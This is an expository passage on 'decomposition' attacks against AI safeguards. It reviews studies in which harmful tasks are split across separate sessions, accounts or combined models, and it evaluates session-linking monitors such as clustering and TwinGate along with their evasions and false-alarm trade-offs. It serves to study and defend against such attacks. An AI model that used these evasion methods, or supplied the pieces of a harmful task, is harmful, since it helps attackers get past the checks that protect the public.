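When someone starts a new session, the model has none of their earlier questions to work from, but the person still has all the earlier answers. Session isolation restricts only what the model can take into account. Suppose the stranger who wants the bakery's recipe asks for parts A, B and C in that order:

| Request | Earlier answers the model has, in one conversation | Earlier answers the model has, in separate sessions | Answers the stranger has afterwards |
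|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | A |
| B | A | None | A and B |
| C | A and B | None | A, B and C |

A language model questioned in separate sessions has all its knowledge in each session but no record of the earlier ones. A user can ask for one part of a procedure in each session and combine the answers, just as they could by questioning several people who each knew one part. An intelligence compartment, by contrast, limits what the reader can learn.

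Separate sessions may even help the stranger, because in one long conversation the model could take A and B into account when deciding whether to answer the request for C.

### One conversation or several

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether separate sessions make a difference. They used two harmful tasks that an expert had divided into smaller steps: making a petrol bomb and making a phishing kit (a fake login page and the email that lures victims to it). They gave nine models the same steps in a single message, in successive messages of one conversation, or in a new session for each step. In separate sessions, a program passed an earlier result to a later step only if that step needed it.

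Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7 per cent with a single message, 26 per cent with one conversation and 37.4 per cent with separate sessions. Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise. Refusals made up a smaller share of failures with separate sessions. The researchers counted a run as a success if it produced half the items on a checklist, which is easier than obtaining every needed piece. They tested only two tasks and used a language model to grade the results. Still, because the steps stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that isolation can help an attacker.

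Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, offer a possible reason. They gave eight models 75 cybersecurity requests, some harmless, some ambiguous and some high-risk. The models complied fully 74.2 per cent of the time when asked directly, but only 57.2 per cent when the request ended a conversation that had worked through the same task step by step. The earlier dialogue, which would be absent from a new session, came up in 54 per cent of the responses that changed from full help to refusal, compared with 5 per cent of those that still gave full help.

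However, the conversations in this test included the original request, which a real attacker would try to hide. The extra context also reduced full compliance with harmless requests from 199 out of 200 to 180.

A new session also removes any record of a refusal. In another test, Yang and colleagues included the same request twice in a conversation and invented the reply to the first copy. Full compliance with ambiguous requests fell from 75.3 to 57.8 per cent when the invented reply was a refusal, and rose to 81 per cent when it was an acceptance.

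Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, found little difference in refusals between fresh and continuing sessions. They asked one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to explain, demonstrate and then exploit each of 50 software flaws. The model refused 44 times when every stage began in a new session and 41 times when the conversation continued. The exploit stage took an average of 15.2 turns in a new session and 5.3 in a continuing one, because the model could build on what it had already done.

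This was a single run with one model. Each exploit request also stated its goal openly, so the provider's filter, which caused most of the refusals, could recognise the goal without the history. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra was one of two models that became more helpful after the step-by-step conversations, so the effect of a long conversation probably depends on the model.

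### Mosaic prompts

Researchers had described the use of separate sessions three years before these tests. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, called it a *mosaic prompt* attack. They wrote a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. A malicious program, for example, may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses. If the user requests every function in a separate session, a filter that checks one of them has neither the other pieces nor S.

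The attack works only if the user knows, or can find out, which pieces to ask for and how to join them. Glukhov and colleagues note that the model itself might sometimes supply this structure. The pieces must also contain something the user doesn't know. Any chat service will supply the letters of the alphabet, for example, but a person who can arrange them into a forbidden text must already know the text.

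They credit the writer Isaac Asimov with a similar idea. In his fiction, robots cannot knowingly harm people, but a plotter poisons someone by giving several robots tasks that each look innocent.

One defence would be to approve every possible question and answer in advance and check all the combinations. This would turn the model into a large lookup table, like the fixed tables a census office publishes, and the number of combinations could make it impractical. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that better filters alone could not solve the problem, so providers should treat it as a computer security problem and use methods such as access controls and user monitoring.

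### Measuring how much the answers reveal

In their 2024 paper on decomposition, Glukhov and colleagues proposed a way to measure the attacker's progress. Let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p₁ their confidence afterwards. The *impermissible information leakage* is

leakage = p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ p₀).

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage |
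|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 1.98 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 0.02 |
| 90 per cent | 99 per cent | 0.09 |

Confidence rises ninefold in both of the first two rows, but an attacker who is still 99.1 per cent unsure has gained little of use. The measure accounts for this by multiplying by p₁. The last row shows that the model also leaks little to someone who already nearly knew the answer. The measure therefore matches Arvin Quist's advice to security classifiers to judge an item by what it adds to the information already released.

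The published version of Glukhov and colleagues' experiment used 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters had flagged. Small attacker models could ask a larger model up to six questions, and filters checked the questions and the replies. Decomposition increased the attackers' knowledge more than PAIR, an automated jailbreak, did, and it set off the filters less often. In an earlier version, one attacker model's knowledge gain averaged 0.95 per biology question with decomposition and 0.43 with PAIR. The filters flagged an average of 0.34 messages per decomposition attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack.

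Decomposition also worked on a model that the researchers had put through *unlearning*, further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Unlearning had reduced the model's score on the full question set from 66 to 37.5 per cent, but the attackers still learned from its answers to their subquestions.

Many decompositions failed, some because the subquestions left out context that the larger model needed. In other cases, the forbidden question asked for a single number that no simpler question could lead to, so the attacker's model repeated the question. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the attacker only had to choose among listed answers.

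### Limiting the leak from each answer

A provider could try to limit the leakage from each answer. Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over all the replies that the model might give to a question. A safeguard has a limit of ε if this average never exceeds ε, whatever the question and whichever of the expected attackers asks it. If someone asks k questions in separate sessions, then

total expected leakage ≤ k × ε + D,

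where D depends on how the answers relate to one another. D is zero if, for instance, the forbidden fact completely determines each of the model's answers.

D matters when the pieces together reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. Suppose someone splits a secret number into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. Either one alone reveals nothing about the secret, so each leaks 0, but anyone who has both can add them. The whole leak is then in D, and a provider that only adds up the separate leaks will miss it, just as Quist's arithmetic left out the damage from a complete set.

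Even when D is zero, leaks add up across questions as they do under a privacy budget, so the more questions the provider plans for, the less each answer can be allowed to leak. If the provider can't link an attacker's sessions, the attacker can ask more questions than the provider planned for.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple safeguard that would meet such a limit. It returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. If L is the most that one answer could leak on average without the safeguard, then

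t = ε ÷ L,

or 1 if L is already below ε. Suppose L is 2 and the provider wants a total leak of at most 0.1, with D equal to zero:

| Questions planned for | Most that each answer may leak | Chance that the service answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 per cent |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.8 per cent |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 per cent |

Honest users face the same chances. At 5 per cent, a baker would get a useful reply to one question in 20, while an attacker who repeated a question 60 times would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one answer.

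Blocking answers at random is crude, and a better safeguard would leave unrelated questions alone. But Glukhov and colleagues proved that every safeguard that keeps to the limit also restricts some honest users. The most that an honest user can learn from an answer is

ε + U + V.

U is how uncertain the answer to the honest user's question would remain to someone who knew the forbidden answer. V is how much the reply leads an attacker to believe permitted conclusions instead of forbidden ones. If someone asks about the price of flour, U is large because knowing the secret recipe would not tell them the price, so they can still learn plenty. If a baker wants to know the same oven temperature as the rival, U is zero. Apart from whatever V allows, that baker can learn no more than ε, the limit meant for the rival. Lowering ε protects the recipe better but also reduces what the baker can learn.

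### Combining a strong model with a weak one

An attacker can get the pieces from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied tasks with a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker gives the harmless part to a capable model, which never has to produce anything forbidden, and the rest to a weaker model that rarely refuses.

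In one experiment, the aim was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, wrote the program without being told about the flaw, and a weaker model then added it. The researchers tried 300 such tasks and also had each weak model attempt them alone, either in one request or in steps:

| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, in steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
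|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 42.7 per cent |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 per cent | 17 per cent | 49.7 per cent |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 per cent | 16.3 per cent | 31.3 per cent |

On its own, Claude 3 Opus completed none of the tasks because it nearly always refused. Dividing the work into steps did little to help a weak model working alone, so most of the improvement came from adding the stronger model.

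Some tasks are harder to divide by hand, so for 130 hacking scripts the weak model instead invented three related but harmless tasks. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8 to 21.5 per cent with help from Claude 3 Opus. In both experiments, success generally increased with the ability of either model. One language model wrote the tasks and another judged the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between them.

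These results show how little a limit set by one provider can cover. If the weaker model runs on the attacker's own computer, nobody else has a record of the harmful part. Even if the strong model's provider linked every session perfectly, it would find only ordinary programming questions. The stranger could also get parts A and B of the recipe from different companies, neither of which would have the other's records. A provider could refuse the harmless part, but then it would also have to refuse honest people who want help writing secure programs.

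A strong model's safety can also change after its release, even if the model stays the same, because a new weak model may be better at using its answers. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations of models for as long as a model remains in use.

For some tasks, an attacker may no longer need the combination. Saebo and colleagues tested three models whose weights anyone can download, and found that they rarely refused risky cybersecurity requests. The models succeeded at 59 to 64 per cent of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. Users can run such models on their own machines, where no company's session rules apply.

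### Six hundred harmful aims

In August 2026 Liao and colleagues tested decomposition on a wider range of subjects. They collected 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 areas, from exam cheating to bioterrorism. A model altered so that it no longer refused requests split each aim into five questions and reworded them neutrally. The model under test answered each question separately. The first model then combined the five answers into a response to the original aim, and was told to add nothing of its own.

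The researchers kept the splitting and combining the same and changed only the model that answered. Eight models each answered 3,000 questions, and another language model classified the replies. A partial refusal withheld something or expressed caution but still contained useful information.

| Answering model | Refused outright | Refused partly | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1 per cent | 5.0 per cent | 84.0 per cent |
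| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 per cent | 19.2 per cent | 79.0 per cent |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4 per cent | 8.7 per cent | 85.9 per cent |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2 per cent | 11.2 per cent | 85.6 per cent |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9 per cent | 3.5 per cent | 94.6 per cent |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2 per cent | 4.1 per cent | 94.7 per cent |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 per cent | 4.5 per cent | 94.8 per cent |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 98.6 per cent |

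GPT-5.2 was the most likely to hold something back, but it rarely refused completely. If its outright refusals were spread evenly and independently, an attacker would get at least some useful information on all five questions for

0.982⁵ ≈ 91 per cent

of the aims. Refusals probably cluster around the most alarming aims, which would make the true share higher.

One aim was to spread false emergency alerts. GPT-5.2 declined to help with a false alert but listed what makes a genuine one credible, which would be useful to an emergency planner but could also be used by the combining model. The rewording had left the word "false" in the question, so at least some of the supposedly neutral questions hinted at the aim.

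Four language models compared the final responses in pairs, judging which gave more practical help towards the same aim. A response won if at least three judges preferred it. In both the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to produce more useful material for the attacker, although they also refused outright more often. DeepSeek-Chat did comparatively badly, probably because its refusals left the combining model with less material.

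Models of the same family differed in size, but they may also have been trained differently. The judges sometimes disagreed too. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, all four agreed on the winner for only 123 of the 600 aims. Their agreement on this pair was 0.066 on a standard scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The judges also scored each response separately from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98, but even Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, averaged 0.85, and most scores were 1. Qwen3-0.6B is unlikely to know how to achieve most of these aims, so the judges may have rewarded text that only sounded specific, or the combining model may have added its own knowledge despite its instructions. No human experts checked whether the responses would work.

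Liao and colleagues did not also pursue the same aims by asking directly or in a single conversation, so their results cannot show how much the separate sessions helped. Isak and Dressman's comparison is better evidence of that. The results for the 600 aims do show that an automated attacker can get answers to most of its questions across many subjects. In the same paper, Liao and colleagues propose searching past sessions for related questions as a defence.

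### A bound on the risk

Liao and colleagues also argue mathematically that better models might be riskier. Training teaches a model to imitate the answers in its training data. If those answers would combine into something forbidden, a model that imitates them more closely should produce similar material.

Let R* be the probability that k answers typical of the training data yield a forbidden result when someone combines them, and let R be the same probability for the model's answers. The *excess loss*, Δ, measures how far the model's answers differ statistically from the typical ones. If Δ is the same on average for each question, then

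|R − R*| ≤ √(k × Δ ÷ 2).

The proof assumes that each answer depends only on its own question, as it does in separate sessions. The statistical differences for k answers then add up to k × Δ, and combining the answers can't increase the total. Pinsker's inequality converts this total into a limit on the gap between the two probabilities.

With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01, the limit is

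√(5 × 0.01 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.16.

So if R* were 0.60, the model's risk would be between 0.44 and 0.76. If R* were 0.05, it would be between 0 and 0.21, so the model might pose no risk.

The bound does not show that risk rises with size. A lower excess loss brings R closer to R*, but R could start above R* and fall towards it. The bound also does not give the value of R*, which depends on what the training data contain and how well someone can combine the answers.

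An excess loss of 0.01 is also very small, because Δ applies to a whole answer. If a model's excess loss were 0.01 per word, Δ for a 100-word answer would be 1, and the bound for five questions would be about 1.58. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so with five questions the bound is uninformative once Δ reaches 0.4. Refusal training may increase Δ further, since it deliberately makes a model answer some questions differently from its training data.

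Liao and colleagues tested the underlying idea on small models they trained themselves. They took 100 sets of instructions from the how-to site WikiHow, broke them into separate facts and added only the facts to the training text. Wider models, which had more capacity, gave the complete instructions a higher probability, although the training text never included them in full. The experiment illustrates how a model might piece together scattered facts, but the largest model had only three layers, so it can't show how strong the effect is in commercial models.

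## Providers that compare sessions and accounts

A provider can compare sessions instead of keeping them apart. The model still answers each request without access to the others, but a separate safeguard checks whether requests from different sessions or accounts belong to the same harmful task. The US Army claimed it could similarly compare separate requests for its unit ratings. Researchers have measured how well such comparisons work for language models.

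A busy service receives too many requests for a safeguard to recheck them all whenever a new one arrives, so the safeguard needs a way to pick out the few that are relevant to the new one.

### The most suspicious requests from one account

The buffer that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2025 compares requests only within one account. To test it, they needed questions that a strong model would refuse and a weak model couldn't answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, along with some on cybersecurity.

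GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3 per cent of the biology questions when the researchers asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7 per cent, and decomposition raised it to 45.3 per cent. After the researchers trained the weak model on only harmless examples to split questions better, decomposition reached 50.6 per cent. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses by the weak model.

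Llama Guard, a filter that read one message at a time, had trouble recognising the pieces of decomposed questions. A filter's *AUC* is the chance that it rates a random harmful message as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on decomposed questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

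The buffer keeps the 30 most suspicious questions from a user's whole history. When a new question arrives, a second model reads the buffer and decides whether to block the user. If the buffer kept the latest 30 questions instead, an attacker could hide harmful questions among harmless ones. For example, if 10 of a user's 400 questions are harmful and evenly spread, the latest 30 will contain fewer than one of them on average.

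The buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 when the second model was the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was a larger model, Llama 3 70B.

Harmless questions could still crowd out harmful ones. If the AUC for single messages is 0.76, a random harmless question outscores a harmful one 24 per cent of the time. In the example above, the average number of harmless questions that rank above a harmful one is

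390 × 0.24 ≈ 94,

and the buffer has room for only 30. The most blatant pieces would still get in, but Brown and colleagues found that this kind of dilution greatly increased false alarms for every model they tried.

In one respect, the experiment was harder on the buffer than ordinary traffic would be, because the innocent users also asked about specialist and sensitive subjects. But it placed all of an attacker's questions under one account. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes time and money and may itself look unusual, though they did not measure how often it would defeat the buffer.

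### Clusters of similar requests

Several of the same researchers later stopped assuming that an attacker uses a single account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first built an attack that used *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a command line. A weaker model divided a hacking exercise into small jobs, described them as ordinary engineering and gave them to GPT-5.2 agents in separate sessions. On a set of difficult exercises, the weaker model solved none alone but 37 to 40 per cent with the agents' help.

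A standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation. At a similar false-alarm rate, it caught only 20 per cent of the attacks that the supervisor had spread across conversations.

The researchers' own monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another program turns the request and its conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
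3. The monitor adds the request to the cluster of earlier requests that it most resembles, whichever accounts they came from. If nothing is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
4. If the request is suspicious, or its cluster has collected several moderately suspicious requests from other sessions, a language model reads the request with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

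The monitor compares each request with each cluster's average, which takes far less work than comparing it with every past request. Few requests reach the last step, so about 99 per cent of traffic takes hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

The researchers tested the monitor on a mix of 50 attacks and harmless records of coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests, and a harmless conversation as a false alarm by the same rule.

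| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0 per cent | 2.72 per cent |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1 to 87.2 per cent | 2.35 to 3.09 per cent |
| 100 | Standard | 55 per cent | 1.47 per cent |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8 per cent | 1.47 per cent |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0 per cent | 9.01 per cent |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0 per cent | 4.30 per cent |

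The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier, but on one measure of delay, an attacker still completed 25 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37 under the standard monitor.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Catching about 85 per cent of attacks meant wrongly flagging roughly 3 per cent of harmless conversations at the lower volume and 4.3 per cent at the higher one. This is probably because a larger volume of traffic contains more harmless requests that happen to resemble an attack.

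Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service. Suppose a provider handles a million harmless conversations a day and 100 attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent, the monitor would interrupt 14,700 of the harmless ones. Even if it still caught 65.8 per cent of the attacks, it would interrupt about 220 harmless conversations for each attack it caught.

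Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found that changing vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version checks several related clusters and removes duplicates.

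The exercise also showed that the monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers tended to reuse variations of the same trick after changing accounts, so their failed attempts accumulated in a cluster. The researchers acknowledge that the final design still can't stop someone who works hard enough to disguise the pieces.

This monitor works without identifying who sent a request, but the pieces have to resemble one another. Steps in a hacking exercise often do, whereas questions about a robot's battery, motor and sensors might end up in three different clusters.

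### Requests that share a purpose

Other researchers have trained programs to recognise pieces of the same task even when their topics differ. Liao and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks separately about security features, home printing, photographs for online listings and resale sites. An ordinary search for similar text would probably not connect these questions.

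In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider cannot reliably tell who sends each request. They trained an embedding program to place all the pieces of one harmful aim close together and harmless requests farther away. They also included each full aim in the training data as a common point for its pieces to cluster around. TwinGate blocks a new request if it lies close enough to at least one earlier request.

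Such a sensitive rule could easily block popular harmless questions. A second program therefore checks whether a new request means almost the same as an earlier one. If so, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision and skips the other check.

The researchers assembled 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful aims, pieces of about 250,000 harmless tasks and about 604,000 unrelated questions. They kept a tenth of the aims and tasks for testing. TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76 per cent of the harmful aims, and it blocked fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed number of recent requests blocked more than 10 per cent of harmless ones.

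An attacker who is refused one piece may get it by asking differently, so the researchers also tested an automated attacker that kept trying. Its success rate fell from about 99 per cent without TwinGate to 9 per cent with it. Rewording every piece raised this to 16 per cent, and text optimised with full knowledge of TwinGate's program raised it to 18 per cent. The attacker did worse than the 76 per cent figure would suggest because TwinGate stored the failed attempts, which made later ones easier to recognise.

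TwinGate can't recognise the first piece of a new attack, because it has nothing to compare it with. In one test it first blocked a request at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had already received an average of between one and two answers. Requiring two similar earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, would delay the first block to request 3.40 on average and reduce the share of attackers' aims caught from 77 to 73 per cent. If a recipe is split into three parts, even the faster rule might block the attacker too late.

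The order of requests also matters. If the stranger asks for A and B and TwinGate then blocks the request for C, it will also refuse an honest baker who later asks for C in almost the same words. But if the baker had asked first, TwinGate might have answered the baker and then the stranger too.

A shared record also means that a malicious user could disrupt the service by planting requests that make TwinGate block other people, much as one user of Jessica Staddon's database scheme could block an item for everyone. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding specially written text to harmless requests, and the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.2 per cent. But those altered requests were unlike anything an ordinary user would write, and someone who simply asked for A and B could still cause TwinGate to refuse an honest request for C.

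Storage limits how far back TwinGate can look. One graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory held about 6 million requests. At the 1,000 requests a second that the researchers used to test storage, it would fill up in

6,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 6,000 seconds,

or 100 minutes. By merging similar entries, TwinGate kept most of its accuracy with room for only a quarter of the traffic, which would extend this to nearly seven hours. More cards would extend it further, but the provider would still have to decide when to forget, as the owner of a database with quotas does.

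IntentAlign, the defence that Liao and colleagues proposed in August 2026, also searches past requests for a shared purpose. Unlike TwinGate, it passes the requests it finds to a language model, which judges them together with the new one. The search program has only 22 million adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. It was tested by giving it one piece of a task and a collection of pieces from many tasks. Its first ten results included 76.6 per cent of the matching pieces, compared with 71.9 per cent for the best of the larger programs. When another model had reworded the pieces, these figures fell to 64.9 and 58.8 per cent.

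The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, recognised 49.5 per cent of the harmful pieces with one related earlier request and 76.5 per cent with five. With five, 91.2 per cent of the pieces it flagged were harmful.

The last figure depends on how many harmful pieces are in the test. If they made up half of it, the judge would have flagged about 7.4 per cent of the harmless ones. On a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, the same judge would flag about 7,400 harmless requests and 77 harmful ones in every 100,000, so only about 1 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

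Liao and colleagues also hid the pieces among 50,000 real questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. IntentAlign's top result belonged to the right task 95.7 per cent of the time, but this fell to 77.2 per cent when the researchers added similar questions from different tasks. In the hardest version of the test, the five search programs they compared succeeded on 51 to 62 per cent of harmful pieces. Similar questions from people with different purposes were therefore a bigger problem than unrelated traffic.

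The search doesn't require accounts, but it can only find requests that the provider has kept. Liao and colleagues warn that attackers who use several providers or anonymous sessions could leave gaps, and that combining unrelated requests could make innocent users look guilty. They recommend using the method to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence. Keeping the requests would also affect the privacy of everyone who uses the service.

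The false-alarm rates for the clustering monitor and TwinGate are based mostly on requests about other subjects rather than legitimate requests for the pieces an attacker needs. TwinGate's rate of 0.2 per cent therefore doesn't show how often it would turn away honest bakers who want part C.

### Networks of accounts that copied a model

Providers sometimes find that thousands of accounts are linked. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its model Claude to improve their own models. *Distillation* means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude.

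Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or an average of

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667

exchanges per account. The average conceals large differences. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges, which works out at over 3,400 each.

Many of the requests looked harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and other technical details of the requests. Some of these details led to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies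 had noticed the same activity.

Much of the access came through commercial services that resell Claude. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying in with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

A larger campaign followed within months. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A programmer could easily use Claude that much, so a limit on each account's activity would have to be very strict to stop such a network.

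In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract the reasoning its models hide from users. A joint advisory on distillation the same month from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), explained that Chinese AI companies spread their requests over several providers and resellers so that nobody could detect the campaign from one place. Even a provider that joined all its own records would have had only part of the evidence. Some resellers also automatically obscured details about the users.

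By October Anthropic had new defences. Early evidence suggested that these had reduced the data copiers obtained by around 90 to 99 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

That would help greatly against copying but might not stop an attacker from assembling one dangerous answer. A 99 per cent reduction in a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges would leave 288,000, perhaps too few to train a competitive model. But the stranger in the bakery example needs only three answers, and the automated attacker in Liao and colleagues' study needed only 3,000 questions to pursue all its harmful aims. With so few requests, an attacker may never produce the repeated patterns and shared timing that exposed the copiers.

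### Espionage and criminals' logs

Attackers have also divided harmful work into small tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations worldwide. According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, a program outside Claude split the operation into tasks that looked like defensive security work and gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts.

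This is evidence that comparing sessions can expose a divided task. It is weaker evidence about comparing accounts because, as Brown and colleagues point out in their paper on the buffer, Anthropic did not specify how the attackers distributed the work among identities. The attackers also wanted Claude to carry out the intrusions, which leaves a longer record than asking for a few facts.

Providers can disclose only the campaigns they find, and they choose which of those to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes its examples as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. The published cases therefore can't show what share of attacks the monitors catch.

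*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by the security research group Cisco Talos, instead uses records of criminals' work with AI coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The criminals had exposed these records online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The records could therefore include misuse that no provider had noticed, although they probably overrepresent careless criminals.

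Cisco Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way to get around the models' safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes one toolkit whose operators in effect compartmented their own operation to hide its purpose from the models. They divided the work among more than a dozen agents so that none had the full objective.

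Simpler methods were enough for most of the criminals. An unverified claim that they had permission often worked, and one criminal who was refused switched to a model without safeguards. The study doesn't compare how often each method worked, so it shows that criminals use decomposition but not how much they depend on it.

Axios reports that some of the criminals also appeared to be using accounts they had stolen from companies. A provider that linked all the requests from such an account would mix the criminal's requests with those of the company's employees, and the account would be in the company's name.

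## Attackers whose accounts cannot be linked

A provider that compares accounts still has to guess which ones belong together. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues worked out how much protection is possible when the provider has no reliable basis for that guess. They analysed the best possible monitor that uses only the requests, then tested eight practical monitors and one with information that no real provider has.

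### Accounts and the people behind them

Sun and colleagues group requests in two ways. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the provider can connect. An *access coalition* is a person or team that collects answers in one place. The stranger with three accounts is one access coalition using three linkable groups. One linkable group can also contain requests from several access coalitions, because a reseller's single account may carry requests from many unrelated customers. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes resellers who illegally sell access to American models in China.

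The provider can observe the linkable groups but not the access coalitions, so it can't know whether three unconnected accounts that ask for parts A, B and C of the bakery's recipe belong to one stranger or to three honest bakers. Sun and colleagues prove this one request at a time. Before the first request, the monitor has the same information in both situations, so it makes the same decision. (If it decides partly by chance, the proof assumes the same random draws.) It therefore has the same information before the second request, and likewise before the third. If it would allow three honest bakers to get one part each, it would also allow the stranger to get the whole recipe.

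A better model wouldn't solve this. The provider could inspect a draft of each answer before release, summarise past requests or examine the model's internal activity. But it would compute all of these from the same requests, so the results would be the same in both situations. The provider needs information from elsewhere, such as a reliable link between the accounts or a trustworthy record of what someone did with the answers.

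To find the limits of monitoring, Sun and colleagues considered an ideal monitor with every advantage except information about who pools the answers. It has the full history of requests, unlimited computing power, and exact information about which requests can be linked and which piece each would supply. If this monitor can't achieve something, no real monitor working from the same requests can either.

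### The fewest requests to withhold

To be certain of stopping an attack, the monitor has to assume that any of the accounts might be pooling their answers. It must block enough requests that the answers it does give never contain a complete set. The smallest number of blocked requests that achieves this is called the *transversal number*.

Suppose two accounts ask for A, three for B and four for C. There are

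2 × 3 × 4 = 24

ways to pick a complete set. Blocking both requests for A breaks all 24, and no single block would, so the transversal number is 2. This is the keystone principle with a price attached. The provider withholds one necessary piece from everyone, and the cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest people request. If a second secret recipe also needed A, the same two blocks would protect both.

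A monitor on a live service may have to block more requests, because it doesn't know which ones are still to come. Suppose one account asks for A and another for B, and the monitor answers both because neither completes a set. If ten accounts then ask for C, it has to refuse all ten, although refusing the one request for A would have been enough.

### The trade-off for a single attempt

A provider might accept some risk to refuse fewer honest users. Sun and colleagues derived the exact trade-off for an attacker who requests each piece once and whose requests the monitor cannot distinguish from honest requests for the same piece.

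Suppose that during one attack 40 honest bakers ask about the ingredients, 25 about the proportions and 10 about the oven times. The attacker's question about oven times is then one of 11 that look alike. A monitor that blocks it with probability r will also block an average of 10 × r honest questions. Blocking the attacker's question about ingredients instead would block an average of 40 × r, so withholding the oven times affects the fewest honest bakers.

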